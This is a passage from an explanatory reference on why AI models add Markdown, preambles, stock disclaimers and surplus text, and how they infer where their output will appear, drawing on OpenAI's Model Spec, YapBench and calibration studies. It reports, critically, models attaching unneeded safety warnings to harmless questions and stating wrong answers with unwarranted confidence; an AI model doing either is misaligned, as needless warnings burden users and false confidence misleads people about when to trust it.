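Large differences between models with similar pretraining data suggest that developers have considerable control over formatting. Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays through their APIs, without a system prompt. GPT-4.1 produced 6.3 Markdown features per 1,000 words, and GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's newest model, produced none. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 6.2 and the later Claude Opus 4.6 about 1. These drops are consistent with deliberate changes, such as GPT-5's default of leaving out Markdown in the API. But the essays can't show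 which stage of training caused the drops, or whether the newer models also use less Markdown in answers to ordinary questions.

Models from different developers have become more alike in some habits and less alike in others. Qiu and colleagues compared five families of open models, using one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Differences between families in whether answers used lists fell by about 40%, while differences in opening phrases rose by 85% and in closing lines by 169%. The convergence on lists might be explained by judges sharing the same tastes or by developers imitating the same few models. Neither explains the divergence in openings and closings, which looks more like the result of developers giving their assistants different conversational styles. Qiu and colleagues caution that model size and architecture also changed over the period, so the trends have no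 single established cause.

Commercial models can also have habits that open models mostly lack. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin writing tic in twelve open checkpoints from various training stages. Ten used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for human writing and 2.4 to 8.7 for models available through APIs. Demonstrations and preference training evidently don't produce this tic on their own. Something about the commercial models' data, training or size must contribute, but the counts alone can't show what.

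### When a cue changes the answer

Chat habits may appear in a terminal or a phone call because the model's training lacked examples from those interfaces, whichever stage of training taught the habits. If demonstrations all come from chat, for instance, they contain nothing that would teach the model to answer differently elsewhere.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines how models link a style of answer to incidental features of the prompt. Tülu 3's training demonstrations include data-extraction tasks that contain phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and call for answers like "YES" or "No". The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Replies from Qwen2 7B, a model from another developer, hardly changed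 in length.

The same wording therefore had a strong effect on one model and almost none on another. Tülu 3 could give short answers, but it had learned to do so based on how the prompt looked rather than what the task needed. Conversely, a voice agent that can speak plainly might not do so if nothing in its prompt resembles the examples that taught it to.

Formats can also move into chat from elsewhere. Tülu 3 sometimes answered ordinary language questions with code when the wording was very formal. Murray and colleagues traced this to its training demonstrations. The word "elucidate" appears in them about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. GPT-5.1 turned a list of everyday suggestions, such as going for a walk if it's sunny, into Python code. The cause is harder to establish in that case because the model's training data isn't public.

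The team directly tested the cause of one habit. Tülu 3 was trained on about 250 examples that corrected false claims about inventions, and it later denied some true ones, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims, reduced the error. This supports the idea that a model needs contrasting examples to learn when a behaviour applies. However, this evidence concerns corrections rather than formatting, and all the tests used single replies in an assistant setting.

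Explicit instructions are often enough to override chat habits. When Freeburg asked for flowing prose without Markdown, eleven of the twelve models produced no Markdown at all, and the twelfth produced very little. Sun and colleagues also found that models could follow requests for plain text or a maximum of 100 words. Models may have been trained on many such direct requests about format. If a prompt says only that the output will go to a loudspeaker, the model has to infer the format.

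Models can add formatting even when told not to. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) describes models that turn ordinary requests into commands for Bash, a program that runs what a user types in a terminal. The prompt said "You will not output markdown or other formatting", but the models often added Markdown anyway. The researchers think instruction tuning is the likely cause but did not test this.

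They also measured how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to write each token of the correct command. On average, the first token was about 10,000 times less likely than the ones after it. This fits the finding by Lin and colleagues that chat training has its largest effect on the start of a response. But the first token also names the tool to run, which is the hardest part to guess, so a tendency to write preambles may explain only some of the gap.

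### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the interface in which judges compare answers. A direct test would start with two copies of a model trained on the same demonstrations. Judges would compare the same pairs of answers twice, once in a chat window and once through a loudspeaker, and each copy would train on one set of choices. If the copies then behaved differently in phone calls, the interface used for the comparisons would be the cause. A third copy could train on both sets, with the interface named in every prompt, to test whether naming it is enough to change the format.

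The claim that chat comparisons cause chat habits in other interfaces remains an inference until someone runs such a test. We don't yet know how much of the unwanted formatting in a real voice agent or coding tool comes from preference training, and how much comes from demonstrations or a developer's chosen default.

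## How a model is meant to work out where its output will appear

A language model can't see how its output is displayed, and it usually won't learn that a table appeared as rows of vertical bars unless a user complains or a tool returns an error. When it is called through an API, it may not know whether a person is reading. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) acknowledges that such a model can't tell whether there is an end user besides the developer, or how its messages relate to what that user sees.

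Developers whose software parses the output use the same API as developers who show it to people, and their requests can look much alike.

### Clues in the request

The model has to rely on what the request contains. Some clues are deliberate statements, and others are by-products of how someone wrote the prompt.

| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit statement, such as "a voice will read this aloud" | The surface itself | It names the surface but leaves the model to infer the format |
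| The system prompt's description of the product | A help desk, a phone line or a coding tool | Many developers organise their prompts with Markdown headings, whatever their product can display |
| A response schema, which lists the fields the output must contain | Software will parse the output | One of the fields may hold text that a person later reads in a chat window |
| The available tools | A tool that edits files suggests coding, and one that transfers calls suggests a phone line | The same model may write both exact tool input and messages to a person |
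| The user's own formatting | Someone who types backticks may see them turn into code boxes | People also type them from habit, or paste text from elsewhere |

A schema is the most reliable of these clues, because a developer has to supply it on purpose. The user's formatting is probably the least reliable. A clue only helps if training has taught the model how to respond to it. Training can also teach the wrong response, as Tülu 3's terse answers to logic questions show.

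### The "interactive" flag

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, published in May 2024, described a setting that would have reduced the guesswork. Messages from a developer or from OpenAI could include a field called `interactive`, which the application would set to true or false and the model would read along with the rest of the message.

With `interactive=true`, the default, the model would use Markdown and a chatty style. It could ask clarifying questions, check whether its answer had solved the problem, and put code in fences even when the code was the whole message. With `interactive=false`, it would use minimal formatting and produce only the requested content. For example, it would return Python code without backticks and go ahead with an ambiguous request without asking for clarification. Developers could override any of these behaviours with instructions in the message.

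The flag could also have been useful in training. OpenAI intended researchers and data labellers to follow the draft when creating RLHF data, though it had not yet used the draft in that form. Under the draft, a labeller comparing a bare HTML form with the same form introduced by "Sure!" should prefer the bare form when the flag is false and the introduced one when it is true. Pairs like these would provide a contrast that chat-only comparisons lack.

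However, one flag can't describe every surface, because it combines whether a person is receiving the output with whether the software displays Markdown. A programmer at a terminal can answer a clarifying question but may see raw asterisks, and a caller on the phone can answer one but can't see anything. Setting the flag to true gives both of them Markdown, while setting it to false stops the model from asking them questions. Either way, the developer would need to write extra instructions that the flag was supposed to make unnecessary.

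The draft described the flag as still being built by OpenAI. By the October 2025 edition, the equivalent list of settings contained only a token limit. That edition still distinguished interactive from programmatic use, but the model now had to infer which one applied.

OpenAI does still give the model some information about where its output will appear. In ChatGPT's voice modes, a system message specifies which mode is in use. OpenAI also says it will inform the model when a developer changes the token limit, so that the model can avoid stopping mid-answer. OpenAI's own software has access to both facts, but not to what a developer's application does with Markdown.

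### Inferring programmatic use

The October 2025 edition tells the model to assume an interactive setting. A developer or user can indicate programmatic use by supplying a JSON schema in the `response_format` parameter or by using wording such as "just the code, with no formatting". The model should then return exactly what the request specifies, without questions or surrounding text.

OpenAI classes this rule and the Markdown default as guidelines, the lowest of its five levels of authority, below root, system, developer and user. Guidelines are the only instructions that context can override without a stated exception. So in principle, a system prompt that describes a telephone service is enough to turn off Markdown, even if it never mentions formatting.

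The HTML-form example from the first section of this reference shows how much can depend on a few words. In the 2024 draft, the corresponding example depended on the flag: bare code was right when it was false, and surrounding text was right when it was true. In the October 2025 edition, the phrase "with no markdown formatting" does the same job. The inference runs roughly as follows:

1. The model starts by assuming that a person is reading in a chat window.
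2. The developer rules out Markdown, which such a reader would have little reason to do, since a code box makes code easier to copy.
3. Software is therefore the more likely reader, and it may put the output directly into a file.
4. The greeting has to go as well as the code fence, although the developer never mentioned greetings.

Without the phrase, the model would have no reason to go past the first step, and the reply with "Sure!" and a code fence would be correct.

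The example is less clear than it looks, because the request also includes "Respond with just the form, not the full HTML file", which remains when the Markdown phrase is removed. Elsewhere, OpenAI treats "provide just the translation" as a sign of programmatic use. Perhaps the difference is that "just the form" limits how much HTML to write, while "just the translation" limits what may surround the text. A developer could easily overlook that distinction. If the software saved the chat-style reply as a web page, a browser would show "Sure!" and three backticks above the form.

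The setting can also affect the content of an answer. In another of OpenAI's examples, the task is to add type annotations to a Python function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug because it starts with zero as the smallest number so far, so for the list 3, 5, 8 it returns zero. When a developer asks for only the modified code, the model should add the annotations, leave the bug and say nothing about it. When a user makes the request in a chat, the model should still leave the bug alone but warn the user and suggest a fix.

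A wrong guess therefore causes problems either way. If the model mistakes a person for a program, the person gets tidy code but no warning. In the opposite case, the warning may end up in the source file and stop the code from running.

Output can also be both structured and conversational. In a third example, a coding-help application forbids plain-text replies and gives the model two functions, one for answering and one for asking a clarifying question. When a user asks for more efficient code, the model should call the second function to ask whether the user cares about time or memory. Software parses that call before the user reads the question. A schema or function call therefore shows that software will handle the output first, though a person may still read it afterwards.

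Sometimes no acceptable answer fits the requested format. OpenAI gives the example of a user who demands a YES or NO answer to whether a private person's phone number starts with 5. Either word would reveal something about the number, so the model should break the format and decline in a sentence. Software that accepts only those two words would have to treat the refusal as an error.

### Markdown with LaTeX

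Unless someone specifies otherwise, the October 2025 edition asks for Markdown with LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. For the derivative of x², OpenAI's sample answer includes this:

    \[ \frac{d}{dx} x^2 = 2x \]

A program that supports LaTeX displays a neat equation. Other programs show the raw backslashes and braces, which are harder to read than stray asterisks, when "2x" would have been enough. Escaping literal characters causes a similar problem. To show an actual asterisk, the model should put a backslash before it so that the display program doesn't treat it as formatting, but a plain-text surface shows the backslash too.

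A Markdown default determines the notation but not how much of it to use, so a two-sentence reply with no formatting is still valid Markdown. Under a separate guideline, the model should use bold, italics and bullets judiciously, to help people scan the answer.

According to OpenAI, a model might work out from general principles whether a coding request calls for an explanation or just runnable code, but its behaviour is more predictable if it has a default. Developers can plan around a default they know about, even if they dislike it.

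### The 2026 revisions

The Spec has changed since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 18 August 2026 that covered teenagers, false premises and models' accounts of their own limits. It also removed outdated guidance for models that can't reason before they answer. The notes list no change to Markdown or programmatic use, though they mention a few other small changes. The removed guidance probably included an exception in the October 2025 edition that let such models write out their reasoning before the answer on hard problems, even though this made the response less direct.

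A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it has reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. It wants models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address, which seem to include not being told where their output will appear.

The revision also added some sections and removed others, so the October 2025 wording isn't a safe guide to the current rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. A complete reversal on formatting is therefore unlikely, but any particular rule may have changed. Developers whose software depends on a formatting rule should check the current edition, and preferably state the format in the prompt anyway.

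### Reasoning models with Markdown off

OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, have the opposite default in the API. According to OpenAI's API documentation, they have avoided Markdown there since the December 2024 version of o1. A developer who wants Markdown can put "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of the developer message. The application sets this line and the model reads it, as with the abandoned flag, but the line controls only formatting.

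GPT-5 has the same default. OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide warns that the model may gradually stop following a Markdown instruction during a long conversation, and suggests repeating the instruction every three to five user messages. Such repetition annoyed the developers on OpenAI's forum, and it also uses extra tokens.

This default is hard to reconcile with the Spec's preference for Markdown "unless otherwise specified". OpenAI may be specifying otherwise in a system message, which it can add to API requests without the developer seeing it. Or the models may depart from the Spec. OpenAI says in the October 2025 edition that its production models don't yet fully reflect the document.

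A model's defaults can also change while an application stays the same. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. Most readers probably welcomed this, but a developer whose page layout relied on bullets they had never asked for may have had to fix the layout.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, but these prompts don't apply to its API. The prompts for the Claude 4 models, from 2025, told Claude to avoid lists in casual conversation and to write reports and explanations in prose unless the user asked for a list. Anthropic could be that specific because it knew how its own apps would display the text. A developer who uses the same model through the API has to write an equivalent prompt or accept the model's default formatting. Freeburg's Markdown counts for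 Claude models came from the API, so they don't measure formatting in the apps.

Anthropic advises API developers to say what they want rather than what they don't want, for example by asking for flowing paragraphs instead of forbidding Markdown. It also advises them to write the prompt in the style they want back, because using less Markdown in the prompt can reduce the Markdown in the answer. If so, developers who organise their instructions with headings and bullets may be encouraging the formatting those instructions forbid.

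Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude is more general. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to consider standards that people expect but wouldn't think to state, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. Anthropic also says it will try to give Claude the context it needs to understand the surface it is running on, which would supply some of the missing information, at least where Anthropic has it.

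Google's documentation for the Gemini API similarly advises developers to specify the output format in the prompt. Its guide to Gemini 3, released in late 2025, says that the model gives direct, fairly brief answers by default and that developers should ask for a chattier style if they want one. All three companies thus leave developers much of the job of describing where the output will appear.

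### How well models follow the Spec

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how closely its models follow the Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 clauses. Researchers wrote the prompts with help from models such as GPT-5 and reviewed each one by hand. Each prompt has a short rubric defining compliance.

In one example, the developer tells the assistant to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and the user asks for three to choose from. Only a reply of one haiku passes, so adding a friendly introduction or writing all three would fail.

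GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Spec, the conversation and the rubric. The median is the final score. A 6 or 7 counts as compliant and anything lower as non-compliant, so a reply that scores 5 for a modest flaw fails, as does one that ignores the instruction.

| Model | Overall compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
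| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking scored almost 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the section called "Do the best work", which contains the rule on programmatic use in the October 2025 edition. Guo and Wolfe report results by section rather than by rule, so the improvement could have come almost entirely from the section's other rules, which cover factual accuracy, reasoning, creativity and unrequested changes to a user's text. The Markdown default is in a separate section on style.

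The test has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause on average, so a separate score for programmatic use would rest on very few examples. Guo and Wolfe call the test a low-resolution view and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. Older models are also at a disadvantage because the Spec changed after OpenAI trained them.

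Another possible source of error is that GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the top-scoring model. The team checked the rubrics against human judgements of sample responses, which should catch many mistakes but can't rule out a slight preference for the grader's own style.

The haiku example tests whether a model follows an explicit instruction, which is easier than inferring a format from a description of where the output will appear. To test inference, one could tell the model that its reply will be read aloud, say nothing about formatting, and check the reply for asterisks. The published collection covers everyday text conversations and leaves out agentic settings, so it provides little evidence about coding agents that write files.

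### When Markdown is worth the risk

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Markdown makes an answer one point better than plain text if the surface displays it properly, and four points worse if the marks appear raw. Let p be the chance that the surface displays it. The expected gain from using Markdown is:

1 × p − 4 × (1 − p) = 5p − 4

Suppose Markdown gains one point if it renders and loses four if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that it renders. The expected score is positive only when p is above 0.8. At a 70% chance, Markdown loses half a point on average, even though most readers would see it properly. At 90%, it gains half a point. In general, if Markdown gains b points when it renders and loses c points when it doesn't, the expected score is positive when p is greater than c / (b + c).

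How likely proper display must be to justify formatting depends on the type of formatting. A numbered list is still readable as plain text, so showing it raw might do only a quarter as much harm as displaying it properly does good, and a 20% chance of proper display would be enough. A wide table or a LaTeX equation can be nearly unreadable when raw, so it needs a higher chance. If software will parse the output and a code fence would do 99 times as much harm as proper display would do good, the chance would have to exceed 99%. When it is unclear where the output will appear, short paragraphs and the occasional numbered list are a fairly safe compromise for human readers, but not for a parser.

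A clue matters when it moves the probability that Markdown will be displayed across the threshold. Suppose that 70% of similar requests come from applications that display Markdown, and that this is below the threshold, so the model should use plain text. If the system prompt mentions a chat window on a company's website, and such descriptions are three times as common among applications that display Markdown as among those that don't, the odds rise from 7:3 to 21:3, or 87.5%, and Markdown becomes the better choice. This assumes that the model interprets the clue correctly. If training has taught it to associate the clue with the wrong format, the clue makes it more likely to choose that format.

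### Declaring the surface or inferring it

The same numbers show roughly how much a declared flag helps. When p is exactly 0.8, always using Markdown gains nothing on average over always using plain text. A flag that is always correct lets the model use Markdown for the 80% of requests where it helps and plain text for the rest, for an average gain of 0.8 points. When p is 0.99, the flag adds only 0.04 points, because always using Markdown already works well.

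These figures assume that every developer sets the flag correctly. If Markdown is the default, as in the 2024 draft, and half of the developers whose software can't display it forget to change the setting, one request in ten produces raw Markdown and the average gain falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If plain text is the default, a developer who forgets to turn Markdown on loses one point of benefit, compared with four points of damage for the opposite mistake. This supports the Markdown-off default in OpenAI's reasoning models, at least for developers who don't specify where the output will appear. The argument is weaker if nearly all of those developers have software that displays Markdown, and the forum complaints suggest that at least some do.

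Inference requires no action from the developer, and it can handle situations that the flag's designers didn't anticipate. For example, a user in a chat may ask for text to paste into a plain-text email. The application would still correctly declare a chat window, but the email should have no Markdown. This is why the 2024 draft let instructions override the flag. But inference is harder to test than the flag, because two prompts that mean the same to a developer can lead the model to different formats.

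The two approaches can work together. An application could state separately whether a person or a program will receive the output and which kinds of formatting the surface supports, and the model could use context for everything else. The statement would have to apply to each piece of output rather than to the whole conversation, because a voice agent may read an address aloud and save it to a database during the same call.

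## Preambles, hedges and surplus explanation in answers to short technical questions

A chat-style answer can be too long even in a chat window, where Markdown displays properly and a person is reading. On Linux and macOS, the command `ls` lists the files in a folder except hidden ones. Someone who asks which flag (an option added to a command) includes hidden files needs only `-a`. The table divides an invented chat-style reply into its parts.

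| Part | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Great question! Here's how to list hidden files in Linux. | 10 |
| Answer | Use the `-a` flag: `ls -a`. | 6 |
| Background | Hidden files are files whose names start with a dot, such as `.bashrc`. They usually store settings. | 17 |
| Specific caveat | The list also includes `.` and `..`, the current folder and its parent; `-A` leaves them out. | 17 |
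| Stock caveat | Note that options may vary depending on your system, so always check the documentation. | 14 |
| Closing offer | Let me know if you'd like help with other `ls` options! | 11 |

The preamble, stock caveat and closing offer take up 35 of the 75 words and help nobody. The stock caveat is also irrelevant, since `-a` does the same thing on Linux and macOS. The background and the specific caveat, another 34 words, help some readers. A beginner may not know about the dot, and a programmer whose script processes the list needs to know about `.` and `..`. For a reader who already knows both, all five parts are surplus, a total of 69 words.

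This reply has more small talk than most. The greeting and the offer make up 28% of it, compared with about 5% for conversational text in the answers that Poddar and colleagues labelled. Its length is realistic, though. Excluding Markdown symbols, it is about 400 characters longer than `-a`, close to GPT-4o's median excess of 396 characters on YapBench's one-line coding tasks.

### How much surplus models produce

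For YapBench, Borisov and colleagues wrote 304 prompts in English. One line of code or a single command can answer 118 of them, and a short, fixed fact can answer another 126. The other 60 are too vague to answer, such as "fix this" or just "42", and for these the minimal answer is a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification. Where several minimal answers were possible, the team chose the most common one. They rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what was minimal.

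The score for each reply is its excess length in characters:

excess = max(0, L − B)

L is the length of the reply without Markdown marks, and B is the length of the minimal answer. If the prompt asks for the freezing point of water in Celsius and the minimal answer is "0", then "0°C" has an excess of 3. Two sentences that add the Fahrenheit figure and the effect of impurities have an excess of 146. A model's overall score is the average of its medians for the three types of prompt.

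The team tested 76 models through an API, with no system prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest overall excess at 23 characters, and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 had the highest at 1,427. The next table shows the median excess on one-line coding tasks for some of the models, with each developer's models listed oldest first.

| Developer | Median excess characters on one-line coding tasks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 14, GPT-4 82, GPT-4 Turbo 616, GPT-4o 396, GPT-4.1 328, GPT-5 21, GPT-5.2 21 |
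| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 286, Claude Sonnet 4.5 442, Claude Opus 4.5 23 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,033, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 257 |
| Z.AI | GLM-4.5 2,096, GLM-4.6 1,318, GLM-4.7 2 |

Newer models don't do better overall. Among the 57 models with a known release date, later ones had slightly more excess, but release date explains only about 4% of the variation (correlation 0.21). But on coding tasks, several developers' latest models are far briefer than their predecessors. A fall from 1,318 characters to 2 between neighbouring versions looks like a deliberate change, although the scores can't confirm that. The results are from January 2026, so they exclude later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began rolling out in July.

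A model can be brief with one type of prompt and not with another. GPT-5's median excess length was 9 characters on factual prompts and 21 on coding prompts, but 273 on vague ones. When Gemini 3 Flash received only "42", it wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows and the character code for an asterisk. Turning on a reasoning mode hardly affected the Claude models, but it halved DeepSeek V3.2's overall excess and tripled Qwen-Plus's.

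The score has no penalty for answers that are too short, so an empty reply would get zero, the best possible score. Borisov and colleagues also don't check correctness, because they say almost any chat model can do these tasks. A useful caveat adds to the score in the same way as "Great question!" does.

Two of their sample replies show that surplus text can teach the reader something or introduce an error. Asked for the Git command that displays the state of a project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote roughly 180 words around `git status`, including sample output and some variations, which a beginner could learn from. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet but then made an error that a minimal answer would have avoided. It added that Pluto has a larger diameter, although its own figures were 4,879 km for Mercury and 2,377 km for Pluto.

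### Writing more when unsure

Length bias in reward models is one likely cause of surplus text. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) proposes another, that models write more when they are unsure. The study tested 14 models of that period on exam questions and on questions about research papers, novels and other texts. Every reference answer was at most three words long, and the prompt asked for a single phrase if possible. Any reply of more than three tokens counted as verbose.

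The share of verbose replies ranged from about 14% for Llama 3 70B to more than half for Mistral 7B. The researchers looked at verbose replies that were at least partly wrong and found several ways in which they avoided a definite answer. Asked for the size of a dataset, one model replied that the dataset was very large instead of giving the number, 3,029. Another, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Other replies repeated the question, or added details or unnecessary formatting.

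Verbose replies were also less accurate. On average, they contained 12 percentage points less of the reference answer than concise ones did, even though a longer reply has more chances to include the right words. Verbose replies did better in some cases, such as with Claude 3 Haiku on one set of documents. Uncertainty rose with reply length in the four models that the researchers examined for it.

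Hard questions could cause both the length and the errors, without one causing the other. In another of the paper's experiments, Zhang and colleagues passed Mistral 7B's verbose replies to GPT-4o for a second attempt, and 16% of the final replies were verbose. The models' separate rates for each set of questions would have given about 15% if their verbosity had been unrelated. So the models were mostly verbose on different questions, which suggests that the difficulty of the question itself isn't the main cause. But a question can be hard for one model and easy for the other.

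Uncertainty can't explain much of the surplus in YapBench, because its coding tasks are so easy. A model that writes 400 extra characters around `ls -a` almost certainly has little uncertainty about the flag. The surplus on easy questions probably comes from a stylistic habit, with uncertainty as a second cause on hard ones.

### Preference data and expressions of doubt

Early evidence suggested that preference training discourages phrases such as "I'm not sure, but I think", even though they make an answer longer and length bias alone would favour them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four preference datasets and found expressions of uncertainty in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, judges chose uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones. They didn't favour expressions of certainty over plain statements, so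 the bias was specifically against uncertainty. Some of this bias may have been justified, because a writer who is unsure is more likely to be wrong.

The team also used a reward model trained on these datasets to score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and uncertain openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a judge would pick the plain one. The reward model had amplified a mild preference into a nearly absolute one, much as other reward models did with length.

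People treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. In another experiment, participants saw only the opening of an imaginary assistant's answer and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when the opening claimed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

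Zhou and colleagues found that nine models were poor at signalling doubt. When asked to state their confidence or explain their reasoning, the models expressed certainty in 20% of answers and uncertainty in 14%. Only 53% of the certain answers were correct. Base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families leaned towards uncertainty, but the versions trained with human feedback leaned towards certainty.

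These models date from 2023, but 2026 tests by Fein and colleagues still found the bias. Newer models did better on honesty and transparency in OpenAI's 2026 test of compliance with its Model Spec, but that category covers much more than hedging.

### Where stock disclaimers come from

These studies seem to predict too few hedges, but users complain of too many. The complaints are probably about empty hedges, whereas the studies measured expressions of real doubt. "I think it's `-a`" makes the answer less confident, while "Options may vary depending on your system" only adds a sentence that sounds responsible. A reward model could easily penalise the first and reward the second, partly for its length. One could test this by having a reward model score `-a` alone, with "I think it's" before it, and with the sentence about options after it.

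Safety training may be another source of unnecessary warnings. Lin and colleagues found that the words used in refusals and safety warnings were among those that chat training changed most. Advice to see a professional is sensible in an answer about chest pain, but the model may learn to add a similar warning to an answer about `ls` if its training examples don't also include harmless questions answered without one.

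Instructions to raters may have a similar effect. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake could do serious harm. That is reasonable, but a rater who has just judged several medical answers may apply the same standard to a question about a command-line flag. Zhou and colleagues suggest training annotators to notice their bias against uncertainty and adding more expressions of doubt to the training data. This could help if the doubt appears where answers are likely to be wrong, but adding it at random would teach models to write more disclaimers. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the problem comes from safety training or from rater instructions.

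Closing offers may be partly deliberate. Many of the approved replies in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec end with a question or an offer. OpenAI says a question should help tailor the conversation to the user, not merely keep it going. One approved reply lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and then invites the user to say if they meant a different Rochester, so the user can see the assumption and correct it.

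### The Model Spec on length and hedging

In the Spec's section on length, "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", OpenAI says it wants responses to be thorough, informative and educational, particularly for complicated topics, step-by-step advice and subjects that need nuance or sensitivity. It also gives efficiency and token limits as reasons for shorter answers, and asks for brief replies to casual chat and simple factual questions.

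Two of its examples show how the right amount of explanation varies. "Paris is the capital of France" is a complete answer, and a reply that starts with the country's history and cuisine is a violation. But "There are probably about 100 piano tuners in Chicago" is a violation on its own, because the reader also needs the assumptions behind the estimate, which should come after the answer. The question about `ls` is clearly like the one about Paris and needs only the answer.

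OpenAI objects to empty hedges, but as a rule of thumb it wants the model to express real doubt whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Suppose, with invented values that respect this order, that these outcomes are worth 3, 2, 0, −1 and −4 points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected values are:

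plain answer: 3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4

hedged answer: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

A plain answer is best when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 75%. A hedged answer is best between about 33% and 75%, and below that it is better not to answer. If an unhedged mistake loses 20 points instead of 4, the threshold for a plain answer rises to 95%. The same level of doubt may therefore call for a hedge in a question about a drug dose but not in one about a film's release date. For `ls -a`, p is close to 1 and a mistake does little harm, so the answer needs no hedge.

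One of OpenAI's examples involves MD5, a function that turns any text into a 32-character string called a hash. A model can't easily compute a hash without a tool, but it may have memorised common ones. For "hello", whose hash appears widely online, the best reply is the hash alone. OpenAI equally accepts a longer reply that recommends a dedicated tool and then gives the hash. It sees a minor fault in "If I remember correctly" followed by the right hash, although that reply is shorter than the one recommending a tool. For the rarer word "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend the tool.

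The August 2026 update to the Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which may affect some of these cases.

### Useful doubt and empty disclaimers

A useful hedge tells the user what the model is unsure of, when the answer will fail and what to do then. For example, `sed -i` edits a file in place, but the macOS version requires an argument after `-i`, which can be empty, and the usual Linux version doesn't. An answer that gives the Linux command could add, "I'm assuming Linux; on macOS, write `sed -i ''`." The sentence "Commands may vary depending on your system" is also true, but it leaves a Mac user with a command that doesn't work.

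A stock disclaimer also appears whether or not the answer is right, so it doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check. Doubt that tracks mistakes can be very informative. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong one. When the assistant expressed doubt only about wrong answers, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. When it gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, their accuracy on the reliable rounds was 86%, and they never fully recovered their judgement of when to trust it.

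Stating an assumption is usually better than asking about it first. A model that replies "Which operating system?" to the `sed` question makes everyone wait, including Linux users, for whom the first command would have worked. If the developer has asked for only code, the assumption can go in a code comment. OpenAI approves of this in an example where the model translates Python into JavaScript and notes the required environment in a comment.

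### What beginners need

Explanation that an expert finds unnecessary may be what a beginner needs. Borisov and colleagues define the minimal answer as sufficient for a typical user, but someone opening a terminal for the first time isn't typical. They may not know where to type `ls -a`, why some of the names in the list begin with a dot, or what to ask next.

This is a good defence of the background in the sample reply and of the specific caveat, but not of the other 35 surplus words, which teach a beginner nothing. Extra text is also riskier for beginners, who are the least likely to notice an error like the one about Pluto.

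How much explanation is worth including depends on its length. At 250 words a minute, the 17 words of background take about four seconds to read. Suppose that a beginner who doesn't get them needs 30 seconds to ask a follow-up question and read the reply. If q is the share of users who need the explanation, including it saves time overall when:

30q > 4(1 − q)

A sentence or two of background is worthwhile if more than about 12% of users need it. The 180-word reply about `git status` takes about 43 seconds to read, so by the same calculation it is worthwhile only if almost 60% of users need the explanation. In practice experts skim, which lowers both thresholds, provided the answer comes first and they can stop there.

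The wording of a question is some evidence of what the asker already knows. Someone who writes "ls flag for hidden files" knows the command, what a flag is and that hidden files exist, so the answer probably doesn't need to define a hidden file. It isn't clear from the question whether they know about `.` and `..`, or which system they use. Brevity alone is weaker evidence than vocabulary, because many people type to a chatbot as they would to a search engine, and a student may have copied the question from an exercise. Earlier messages are often a better guide. A user who has just asked what a terminal is will probably welcome the longer answer, even if their next question is short.

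Misjudging a reader's expertise usually leads to one follow-up question, but with some commands the consequences can be much worse. `rm -r` deletes a folder and everything in it without moving anything to the bin, so an answer that recommends it should say so, even to someone who sounds like an expert.

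## Markdown, lists and long answers in speech

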